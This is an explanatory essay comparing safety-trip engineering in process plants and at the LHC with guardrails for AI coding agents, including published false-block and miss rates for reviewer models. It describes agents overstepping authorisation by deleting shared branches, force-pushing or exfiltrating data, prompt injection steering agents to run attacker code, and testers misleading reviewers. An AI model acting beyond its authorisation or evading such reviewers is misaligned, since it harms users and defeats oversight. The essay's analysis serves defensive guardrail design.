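# Balancing false blocks against missed hazards in guardrails for AI agents

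## What safety trips and agent guardrails do, and the two ways each can fail

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending requests to other systems. A guardrail is any layer that can stop one of those actions before it takes effect. It can fail by stopping a harmless action that the user had authorised (a *false block*) or by letting through an action it should have stopped (a *missed hazard*). Making a given guardrail stricter usually means fewer missed hazards and more false blocks, so whoever builds one has to decide how many of each to accept.

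Process-safety engineers face the same two errors in the systems that shut down chemical plants and offshore platforms when something goes wrong. Their practice is older and more explicit, with a separate numerical limit for each error, and much of the vocabulary below comes from it. Whether their methods carry over to agents depends on how shutdown systems and agent guardrails work and how they fail.

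### A high-pressure trip

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a typical protection for a tank that can rupture if the pressure inside climbs too high. A transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a fixed limit called the "high high" setpoint. (A lower "high" setpoint only raises an alarm.) When the reading exceeds the limit, the controller switches a small electrically operated valve, which closes the large shutdown valve on the pipe.

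Engineers call the transmitter the *sensor*, the controller the *logic solver* and the shutdown valve the *final element*. Together they perform a *safety instrumented function*, which *trips* when it acts. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), usually cited as IEC 61511, is the process industry's international standard. It covers the whole chain from sensor to final element, since even a perfect sensor is no use if the valve sticks.

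A *demand* is an event that requires the function to respond, here the dangerous rise in pressure. The *safe state* is the condition in which the risk of harm is gone or low enough. For an oil and gas facility, that normally means shutdown, but Lundteigen lists cases where stopping is unsafe. An aircraft has to keep flying to an airport, and some chemical processes have to run until a reaction is complete because interrupting them could cause a runaway.

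Designers also choose what happens when the equipment itself fails. A *fail-safe* shutdown valve has a spring that closes it when the power goes out, so a power cut cannot leave the tank unprotected. However, a power cut also stops the plant when there is no hazard.

A safety function must therefore act when a demand occurs and not act without one, according to *Introduction*, a course text based on Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems. Failing to act on a demand is a *dangerous failure*, and acting without one is a *spurious trip*, or nuisance trip. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains that the standards class the faults behind spurious trips as "safe failures" because the plant ends up in its safe state. That label slightly understates the risk, because an airbag firing in normal driving can itself create a hazard and restarting a plant after any shutdown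 carries added risk, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

### A coding agent and its guardrails

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the guardrails around the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist locally, on the user's machine, or remotely, on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

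A language model can delete something only by producing a *tool call*, a structured request that the surrounding software then executes. A guardrail acts on the request before the software executes it. Four kinds of guardrail are in common use, and they handle the branch deletion quite differently.

Fixed rules compare a command with a list. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples from the company's own coding agent, Codex. One rule lets the agent view and list proposed code changes without asking, and other rules can block a dangerous command or send it for approval. A rule against deleting remote branches would have caught the deletion, but it would also catch the same command when the user had asked the agent to delete three specific remote branches.

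A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, such as which folders they can write to and whether they can use the network. If the sandbox blocks network access, the deletion fails because the remote branches are on another machine, but every legitimate upload of finished work fails too. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

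A *reviewer* is a second model that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see tool outputs or the agent's commentary, so that persuasive text from the agent cannot affect the decision. OpenAI's reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve a low-risk action or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. Unlike a list or a sandbox, a reviewer can assess whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server.

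The last kind is the human prompt, where the software pauses and asks the user to approve or refuse an action. The user knows best what the request meant, but this helps only if they read the question.

Products stack these layers. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fixed list allows read-only tools, edits inside the project folder pass because version control can undo them, and most other actions, including shell commands such as the branch deletion, go to the reviewer. If the fixed list lets a hazardous action through, the reviewer never sees it, so it counts as a miss for the stack but not for the reviewer. An error figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which layer it describes.

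The terms of the two fields line up as follows.

| Plant | Agent |
|---|---|
| Demand | A hazardous action that the agent proposes |
| Sensor | The material the guardrail receives, such as the command and the user's messages |
| Logic solver | The rule, reviewer or person that decides |
| Final element | The software that runs or withholds the tool call |
| Safe state | The action has not run |
| Spurious trip | False block |
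| Dangerous failure | Missed hazard |

The analogy between safety trips and guardrails is weakest in the safe-state row. Blocking a deletion leaves everything as it was, but blocking the fourth of six steps in moving a database can leave it half moved, which is more like the interrupted chemical reaction than the closed valve.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Every proposed action is either hazardous or harmless, and the guardrail either blocks it or allows it.

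| | Guardrail allows | Guardrail blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, authorised action** | Correct pass | False block |
| **Hazardous action** | Missed hazard | Correct block |

Each error has its own rate, and each rate stays within one row of the table:

- false-block rate = false blocks ÷ all harmless actions
- miss rate = missed hazards ÷ all hazardous actions

Statisticians call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate, and Anthropic reports its reviewer's errors in those terms. The two rates are measured over separate sets of actions, so neither can be calculated from the other.

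Merging the two into one "accuracy" figure, the share of all decisions that were right, can mislead. Suppose an agent proposes ten actions while tidying the repository. Eight are harmless: listing the local branches, listing the remote ones, fetching the latest state of the project, and deleting five local branches that the user wanted gone. Two are hazardous: the bulk deletion on the shared server, and a "force-push" that overwrites shared history there. Three set-ups handle this session differently.

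| Set-up | False blocks | Missed hazards | Accuracy | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict guardrail | 2 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 25% | 0% |
| Looser guardrail | 1 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 80% | 12.5% | 50% |
| No guardrail | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

All three score 80%, including the one that does nothing.

In practice, the share of proposed actions that are hazardous, called the *base rate*, is presumably much lower than two in ten, and a lower base rate makes accuracy a worse guide. With two hazards in 1,000 actions, having no guardrail is 99.8% accurate, even though it misses both hazards. A guardrail that catches both but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless actions, about 20 of them, is only 98% accurate.

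That guardrail blocks 2% of harmless actions, which is its false-block rate, yet about 20 of its 22 blocks, or 91%, are false. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and a user who notices the guardrail only when it interrupts will have the second in mind.

Sorting actions into the two rows is harder for agents than for plants. An instrument can show whether pressure is above the limit, but whether deleting a remote branch is hazardous depends partly on what the user agreed to, so the same command can belong in different rows in different sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated that as permission for a force-push the user had never mentioned.

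### Faults over time and misjudged inputs

The fields differ most in why the protection fails. A plant trip mostly fails because a part has broken. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how components fail at random, some dangerous failures stay hidden, and the chance that a hidden one is present grows until somebody tests the system and repairs it.

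Suppose a single part fails dangerously and silently at a rate θ, and engineers test it at intervals of T. The chance that it is broken rises from close to zero just after a test to about θT just before the next one, as long as θT is small. The average probability that the part fails when a demand arrives is therefore θT/2. King (2008), in *Assessment of High Integrity Instrumented Protective Arrangements*, applied this formula to a high-pressure trip at a British major-hazard site with tests every three months. Each trip valve had an average failure probability of 0.004167, or about one failure in 240 demands, which corresponds to one dangerous fault in roughly 30 years of service. Testing the same valve twice as often would halve that probability.

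Plant engineers measure failures per unit of time or per demand. HSE's guidance on control systems uses the probability of failure on demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously. Engineers measure spurious trips per unit of time because these happen without a demand.

None of this describes a reviewer well, because a reviewer's errors come from misleading inputs rather than wear. An input similar to one that misled it before is likely to mislead it again, however recently anyone tested it. The reviewer makes no errors while the agent proposes nothing, so it makes sense to measure its error rates per decision rather than per hour, as misses per hazardous action and false blocks per harmless action. These rates depend on the mix of inputs as well as on the reviewer. Moving the reviewer from routine code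 editing to managing live servers may change both rates, even if the model stays the same.

Plant safety trips can also misread their inputs. Lundteigen and Rausand count "false demands", such as a fire detector set off by reflected sunlight, among the causes of spurious trips. Some plant functions also rely on a person to respond to an alarm, and for these HSE does use a failure rate per demand, typically one in ten for the operator in a well-designed system. That operator is probably the closest thing in a plant to a reviewing model. Guardrails can also have plain faults. A reviewing model may be unreachable, and its designers must then choose, as valve makers do, between stopping everything and letting everything pass.

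### Counting votes

Both fields combine several checks, and the notation is confusing unless it is clear which outcome the votes are for. Process engineers write *MooN*, "M out of N", for an arrangement that trips when at least M of its N channels signal a trip. In the pressure trip that King studied, either of two pressure switches could stop the flow of a reactant, which is 1oo2. Ye gives an example with three pressure transmitters, two of which must register 48 bar before the system acts (2oo3), and two shutdown valves in series in the same pipe. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the valves are also 1oo2, although no software counts their votes.

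Lundteigen always counts votes towards the safety action, which here means counting **votes to block** an agent's action. People who write guardrails tend to count approvals instead, which reverses the numbers. If a rule needs A approvals from N reviewers and none abstains, N − A + 1 votes to block are enough to stop the action. A rule that needs all three reviewers to approve is therefore a 1oo3 blocking rule, the strictest for three reviewers, and a rule that needs only one approval is 3oo3, the most lenient. A two-out-of-three majority is 2oo3 under either count.

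Ye derives the same expression for spurious trips. An MooN arrangement trips without cause when M channels falsely signal a trip together, so preventing a spurious trip requires at least N − M + 1 channels that don't signal one. With three reviewers under 1oo3, one mistaken vote to block causes a false block, while a hazard gets through only if all three miss it. Under 3oo3, a false block requires three mistaken votes, while a hazard gets through if any one reviewer misses it.

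## How process safety sets separate limits for false trips and failures to trip

To choose sensibly between a strict voting rule and a lenient one, a designer must first decide how many errors of each kind the plant can tolerate. Process engineers write both limits into the *safety requirements specification*, the document that governs the design. They set a maximum for the average probability that the function fails when a demand occurs (PFDavg) and a maximum for the number of spurious trips per year. They derive the PFDavg limit from the harm an accident would do, and the spurious-trip limit mainly from the cost of a needless shutdown.

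### From a tolerable accident to a required PFDavg

The process industry makes heavy use of a method called *layer of protection analysis*. As Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, explains it, the engineer takes the frequency of the event that starts the trouble and multiplies it by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails. The product is how often the accident would happen without the new safety function. The gap between that figure and the tolerable frequency is what the new function has to supply:

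required PFDavg = tolerable accident frequency ÷ (demand rate × failure probabilities of the other layers)

In this example, which uses invented figures, a blocked outlet raises the pressure in the tank with the high-pressure trip to a dangerous level once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A mechanical relief valve should then vent the tank, but it fails one time in 100. Without the trip, the tank would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year. The company tolerates one rupture in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year, so the trip may fail on at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.01 of demands. Its *risk reduction factor* is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100.

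The required PFDavg depends heavily on the demand rate. If the outlet blocked once a year instead of once in ten, the trip would need a PFDavg of 0.001. Credit for another layer loosens the requirement. If the plant's ordinary control system could also cut the inflow, and the engineer counted it as reducing the risk fivefold, the trip would need a PFDavg of 0.05. IEC (2003), the first edition of the process standard, keeps the credit for an ordinary control system below a factor of ten and notes that part of that system may have started the event.

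Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. IEC gives the example of deposits that might plug both the relief valve and the sensors. Suppose a tenth of the relief valve's failures come from deposits that also block the trip's pressure sensor. The two layers then fail together on about 0.11% of demands instead of 0.01%, and the tank ruptures about eleven times as often as the company tolerates. Where engineers cannot ignore such connections, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which can model them.

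The tolerable frequency itself cannot be calculated. Todd and Kwiatkowski (2016), in *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies*, call drawing such boundaries subjective and point out that one organisation may accept a risk that another would not. The precision of the final PFDavg can hide this subjectivity.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which the process standard draws, groups the results into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the bands for functions that act on demand:

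| Level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | Above 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | Above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | Above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | Above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The tank's trip, with a PFDavg of exactly 0.01, is at the strict end of SIL 1. Each level spans a factor of ten, so the level alone is a loose specification. A trip with a PFDavg of 0.09 would also be SIL 1, but the tank would rupture nine times as often as the target allows. When an analysis calls for SIL 4, the strictest level, IEC tells engineers to consider making the process inherently safer or adding other layers, because such high performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

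IEC also acknowledges that engineers can assess many *systematic* causes of failure only qualitatively. These are mistakes in specification or design that cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Most of a reviewing model's errors are of this kind, so a SIL band is a doubtful way to rate one.

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) closed voting on the third edition of Part 1 on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected date. The new edition clarifies how AI falls within its scope, but its AI requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis, and it refers readers elsewhere for guidance.

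### Checking one channel against the target

The process standard requires engineers to verify by calculation that each function meets its target. The simplest case is a single channel, with one sensor, one logic solver and one valve. Let λ be its rate of *dangerous undetected failures*, which are faults that would prevent a trip and that the equipment's own diagnostics do not detect. Only a *proof test*, a periodic check that the function still works, reveals them. Let T be the time between proof tests.

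If the channel works just after a test, the probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Ye notes that this is close to λt as long as λt is much smaller than 1. A demand can arrive at any moment between tests, and averaging λt over the interval gives the formula that King used for the trip valves:

PFDavg = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = (1/T) × (λT²/2) = λT/2

With 0.02 such failures a year and a yearly test, PFDavg is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, which just meets the tank's target. Averaging the full exponential gives 0.0099, so the shortcut is accurate here. It becomes inaccurate when parts fail often or tests are rare. When λT reaches 1, the shortcut gives 0.5, but the exact average is 0.37.

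The formula assumes instant repair and a test that finds every fault. Repair time hardly matters: the 61508 Association allows 120 hours for mending a valve, which would add about 0.0003. Imperfect tests matter a great deal. In the association's valve example, the test checks that the valve closes and how long it takes, but does not check for internal leaks, and so covers 85% of the ways the valve can fail. The other 15% stay hidden until someone restores the valve to new condition. If that happens every ten years, the same failure rate gives

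PFDavg = (0.02 × 0.85 × 1/2) + (0.02 × 0.15 × 10/2) = 0.0085 + 0.015 = 0.0235

which is more than twice the target. The small share of faults that the test cannot find contributes more than all the faults it can.

### Who limits spurious trips, and on what grounds

Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511-1 requires the specification to state a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety instrumented function. The standard does not set that maximum, and Ye points out that it also gives no formula for calculating a design's spurious trip rate. Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore the requirement because the standards class the faults that cause spurious trips as safe.

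The company that runs the plant and the engineers designing for it therefore make the choice. Lost production is usually the easiest cost to estimate. Besides the added risk of restarting, Lundteigen and Rausand count the stress that stopping and starting puts on equipment. Operators may also lose confidence in a function that trips too often, and Ye warns that they may then bypass it.

Suppose a needless shutdown of the tank's unit costs $400,000, and the company will accept an average loss of $20,000 a year from needless shutdowns caused by this function. The limit for spurious trips is then 20,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Even at that limit, a plant with 100 such functions would average five needless shutdowns a year.

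Designers also weigh the false trips that extra hardware would prevent against its price. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a manual for plant-management software, gives an example with one pressure sensor that trips the unit falsely 0.01 times a year. Each trip stops production for four hours at $100,000 an hour, so the expected loss is $4,000 a year. If a second sensor is added and the unit trips only when both agree, the remaining false trips come mainly from faults that affect both sensors at once. Cenosco puts these at 4% of the total, which makes 0.0004 trips a year and a loss of $160. (The manual misplaces a decimal point and gets $1,600.) The second sensor therefore saves $3,840 a year. The software subtracts depreciation, testing and repair costs from that saving, and treats the purchase as justified if the return on capital exceeds 15%.

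Cenosco says such calculations rarely include safety, because a spurious trip leaves the process in a safe state. Leaving safety out ignores the start-up risk, so it probably understates the second sensor's benefit.

### Where spurious trips come from

Some spurious trips start with a faulty part in the safety function itself. A sensor may drift upwards and give too high a pressure reading, or a valve may close on its own. For a single channel, Ye's spurious trip rate is the sum of the parts' safe failure rates. It doesn't depend on the test interval T, because operators can see a spurious trip without running a test.

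False trips and failures to trip can come from different parts of the system. The table below is for a trip with one transmitter, one logic solver and one valve assembly. It uses failure rates from the 61508 Association, converted from hours to years.

| Part | Dangerous undetected failures per year | Safe failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Logic solver | 0.0002 | 0.0296 |
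| Valve assembly | 0.0184 | 0.0342 |
| Whole function | 0.023 | 0.068 |

With a yearly test, this function's PFDavg is about 0.0115, slightly worse than the tank's target of 0.01. Testing every six months lowers it to 0.0057. Testing more often doesn't change the spurious trip rate, which stays at 0.068 a year, above the budgeted 0.05. To lower that rate, the company would have to look at the logic solver, which accounts for over 40% of the spurious trips. The logic solver accounts for under 1% of the dangerous undetected failures, so a designer who tracked only PFDavg would have no reason to change it.

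When the equipment detects a dangerous fault in itself, the designer can have it trip the plant immediately. On the same data, this adds 0.037 trips a year, raising the total to about 0.105, or one every nine or ten years. For a function with no spare channel, IEC also allows the plant to keep running during the repair, provided other measures reduce the risk at least as much as the function did.

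Other spurious trips occur even when every part works. Lundteigen and Rausand's category of false demands includes misread signals, such as sunlight on a fire detector, and real but unintended signals, such as the flame from a welder's torch. Better hardware would not prevent a trip caused by the torch, because the detector has correctly found a flame.

Loss of power or compressed air can also cause false trips in *de-energise-to-trip* functions, such as one with a spring-closed valve, because they trip when the supply fails. An *energise-to-trip* function needs power to act, so a power cut leaves the plant running but unprotected. IEC therefore requires such designs to detect a broken circuit or lost supply and to have a backup source such as a battery. Ed Marszal argues in the Kenexis podcast on functional safety that "fail safe" is too vague for engineers to use, and that they should specify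 which of the two designs they mean. His example of a function that typically needs an energise-to-trip design is the valve that releases pressure from a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks down heavy oil with hydrogen.

### When a safe failure causes a demand

The standards call a failure "safe" based on the function in which it occurs, but the same failure may be hazardous to the rest of the plant. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of the outlet valve on a production separator, a vessel that splits the flow from oil wells into oil, gas and water. If the valve closes without cause, material keeps flowing in but cannot get out. The closure then places a demand on whatever protects the separator from overfilling or excess pressure.

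In the layer-of-protection arithmetic, one function's spurious trips can make another function's target harder to meet. Suppose a safety valve downstream of the tank closes spuriously 0.05 times a year and blocks the outlet each time. The demand rate on the tank's pressure trip then rises from 0.1 to 0.15 a year, and the trip's required PFDavg tightens from 0.01 to 0.0067, which moves the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

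Trips that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. The specification must identify safe states that create a separate hazard when they occur together, and IEC gives the example of several units releasing gas to the same flare system at once. A site-wide power cut could trip many units simultaneously in a plant with many de-energise-to-trip functions.

Restarting is risky partly because, as Ye notes, people have to investigate the trip, reset the system and bring the process back up, and they can make mistakes at each step.

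### False dumps at the Large Hadron Collider

The same separation exists at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. At full energy, each of its two beams stores as much energy as 80 kg of explosives (Wenninger, 2016, *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*). About 4,000 monitors detect particles straying from the beam, and many other systems can also signal for a stop. The protection system then steers the beam out of the ring into a block of carbon within about 270 microseconds. CERN staff call this a *beam dump*. A missed dump can wreck equipment, while a false dump takes time away from experiments.

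*Introduction to Machine Protection* (2016) defines a false dump as one that stops operation when there is no risk, for example because a temperature sensor gives a wrong reading. Todd and Kwiatkowski write that greater tolerance of abnormal conditions keeps the machine running but generally makes it less safe. CERN's engineers modelled their design process on IEC 61508, although the law did not require CERN to build the machine protection system and a different system protects people.

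They also estimated the two failures separately before the machine started. Uythoven and Filippini calculated, for one subsystem, how many requested dumps it would fail to carry out and how many false dumps it would cause each year. For the whole protection system, Filippini (2005) predicted 41 false dumps a year, give or take six, or about 10% of all *fills* (the periods when a beam circulates). The safety estimate was far less certain, ranging from SIL 2 to SIL 4 depending on conditions that nobody could know until the machine ran.

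Operation has tested one of the two predictions more than the other. Wenninger reports that failures in the protection system caused roughly 14% of beam dumps in 2012, and judges the observations broadly in line with the forecasts. However, 65% of these false dumps came from a source the forecasts had left out: radiation upsetting the electronics that protect the superconducting magnets. The agreement on the total may be partly luck, especially since the forecasts assumed 7 TeV beams and the machine ran at 4 TeV.

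No beam loss had damaged any component by the time Wenninger wrote. But missed dumps, unlike false dumps, are too rare for their rate to be estimated by counting, so a few years without damage are not enough to tell whether the chance of a missed dump is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

The number of spurious trips also depends on how they are defined. Wenninger's 14% covers failures of the protection equipment. It leaves out about 20 dumps a year that seem to have come from dust falling into the beam, where the monitors correctly registered a loss above their limit. Some of those dumps may also have been unnecessary, so anyone setting a limit on spurious trips has to decide whether to include cases like these and the welder's torch.

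CERN has since stated separate target rates for "blind failures" and false dumps in the replacement for the system that relays dump requests (Osman, 2021, *BIS2*).

### Which limit takes priority

When the two limits conflict, both fields usually meet the safety target first and then reduce false trips as far as that target allows. Ye calls ensuring safety the function's primary objective and limiting spurious trips an additional one. Wenninger ranks avoiding damage highest. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) sets the goal of making the machine as available as possible once it reaches a given level of safety.

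The rule matters when a designer wants to reduce spurious trips. Requiring two sensors to agree before a trip makes spurious trips less frequent, but it also roughly doubles the chance that the sensors fail to trip when they should. Cenosco therefore tells designers to check that the new arrangement still meets the target PFDavg, even when the financial case is good. Companies often buy a third sensor and let any two trip the plant.

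Putting safety first means meeting the PFDavg target, not making the plant as safe as possible. A company that has met the target may put its remaining effort into keeping the plant running. Not everyone describes this as ranking safety above production. Lundteigen and Rausand report that ISO/TR 12489, a guide to reliability analysis for the petroleum industry, recommends a balance between the two. The two positions may be close in practice, since a safety function no longer meets any safety target once operators have bypassed it because of its false trips.

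A stronger objection is that false trips may not need a numerical limit at all. Marszal argues in the Kenexis podcast that allowing an infinite rate can be sound engineering, presumably where a false trip does little harm. A separate Kenexis article proposes replacing the calculations with a cost threshold. If a false trip would shut down the plant and cost more than about $500,000, the designer adds enough redundancy that one false signal can't cause a trip. Otherwise, the designer adds no redundancy. The article argues that this produces better designs with less work.

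The rule is easy to apply, but following it can exceed a budget. The tank's shutdown costs $400,000, so under the rule the single channel would stay as it is. At 0.068 trips a year, that channel loses about $27,000 a year on average, more than the $20,000 the company was prepared to accept. The rule is based only on the cost of one trip, so it doesn't account for how the cost of frequent trips adds up. Neither proposal would relax the limit on dangerous failures.

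## Measured false blocks and misses in deployed agent guardrails

An engineer can use published failure rates for transmitters and valves to start checking a trip against its two limits. The nearest equivalents for agent guardrails are the error rates that Anthropic and OpenAI published in spring 2026 for the reviewers in their coding agents, plus a few independent tests. The results vary widely, with reported miss rates for Anthropic's reviewer alone ranging from about 6% to 70%. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in the actions used to test it.

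### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends an action to its reviewer only if fixed rules haven't already allowed it, as they do for read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. Users can add rules that always allow certain actions, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one allowing every Python command.

The reviewer has two stages. In stage 1, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the model doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before answering, and its second verdict is final. Stage 2 can therefore release an action that stage 1 flagged, but it can't catch a hazard that stage 1 missed.

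Both stages apply the same written policy. In March 2026 the policy had more than twenty rules about what to block, such as overwriting shared history or sending internal data to an outside service. It also had a few exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already lists. Anything the agent chose for itself counted as unauthorised until the user approved it.

Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other inputs, which affected both misses and false blocks. When the reviewer could read the agent's commentary and the tool outputs, it did worse on a test set of real overreach. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest hazards but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

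### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic measured false blocks on one dataset and misses on two others.

| | False-block rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees using Claude Code. In an *overeager* action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, as with the remote branches. *Exfiltration* means sending private data outside. Anthropic generated those attempts artificially and disguised many of them.

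On the real traffic, stage 1 alone would have blocked about 850 harmless calls, and adding stage 2 cut that to about 40. But the full pipeline also missed more overeager actions, allowing 17% of the 52, compared with 6.6% for stage 1 alone.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to 9 misses, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52. Anthropic doesn't explain this, though averaging over repeated runs could produce such a figure. The false-block rate is much more precise. Forty blocks in 10,000 calls give an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, assuming the calls are independent.

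Anthropic took all 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and a reviewer may well be worse at spotting the cases that people overlook. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and other calls that skip the reviewer. If they do, the reviewer wrongly blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks.

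Anthropic considers auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a large improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every approval prompt carefully. Its engineers tried to reduce the misses by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Later figures cover only misses. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands that the company also showed to 1,053 human testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never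 had access to some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples. But because Anthropic published no new false-block rate, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from blocking more actions overall.

### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Codex reviews far fewer actions. Its agent works in a sandbox where, by default, it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, review starts only when the agent asks to go beyond these limits, for example to reach the network, edit a file elsewhere or open a new website. Without Auto-review, each of these requests would stop the session until a person answered.

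A second Codex agent rules on the request. It reads the user's messages, the first agent's visible commentary, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. OpenAI's reviewer therefore has facts that Anthropic's lacks, such as the output of a command that lists who owns each branch, but it also reads more text that could mislead it.

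*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the review process with 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer handled the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

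The reviewer's error rates exclude any harm the agent can do inside the sandbox, such as wrecking the files in its own folder.

### Why an approval rate is not a false-block rate

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of boundary-crossing requests from March 2026. That rate covers both harmless and hazardous requests, so the other 0.9% is not the false-block rate. A high approval rate also doesn't show that a reviewer catches hazards, since one that approved everything would reach 100%.

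Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and misses 10% of hazardous ones. If 2 requests in 1,000 are hazardous, it blocks about 7 and approves 99.3%. If 50 in 1,000 are hazardous, it blocks about 50 and approves 95%. The approval rate drops by more than four points even though the reviewer's error rates are the same.

OpenAI's sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had already approved, and 0.9% is the false-block rate if all of those requests were harmless. But Trębacz and colleagues list users approving commands they don't fully understand among the reasons for building Auto-review, so some of the denied requests may have been hazards that a user mistakenly approved. In that case, the true false-block rate is probably a little below 0.9%.

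They also report that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, including those that stayed in the sandbox. That figure helps predict interruptions, but it is weak evidence of the reviewer's judgement because the reviewer never saw most of the actions.

OpenAI measured misses partly on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer's *recall*, the share of hazardous actions it catches, was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions, so it missed 9.7%. These cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

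When hostile instructions hidden in material the agent read prompted it to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data, the reviewer caught 99.3% of those actions and missed 0.7%. Across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, it caught 90.2% and missed 9.8%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed.

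OpenAI's 9.7% can't safely be read as better than Anthropic's 17%, because one test set is synthetic and the other came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also don't give the size of their set, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its rate. Testers have also misled reviewers of this kind into approving actions they should have stopped.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

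Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts vary in how specific the instruction is, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake would do.

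In one case the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The queue holds a matching job and others that the agent must leave alone, some with very similar names. For each prompt, fixed rules determine which items the user has authorised. The researchers ran the agent in isolated containers with mock command-line tools and examined all 253 actions that changed something. A language model classified each action as inside or outside the authorised set. A person checked 50 of these classifications and agreed with 44.

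| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 actions the reviewer saw | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

The reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it saw. The guardrail as a whole missed 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), because another 51 unauthorised changes never reached the reviewer. Another 42 harmless edits also skipped review and so could not be blocked, which lowered the false-block rate from 31.9% for the reviewer to 19.8% for the whole guardrail.

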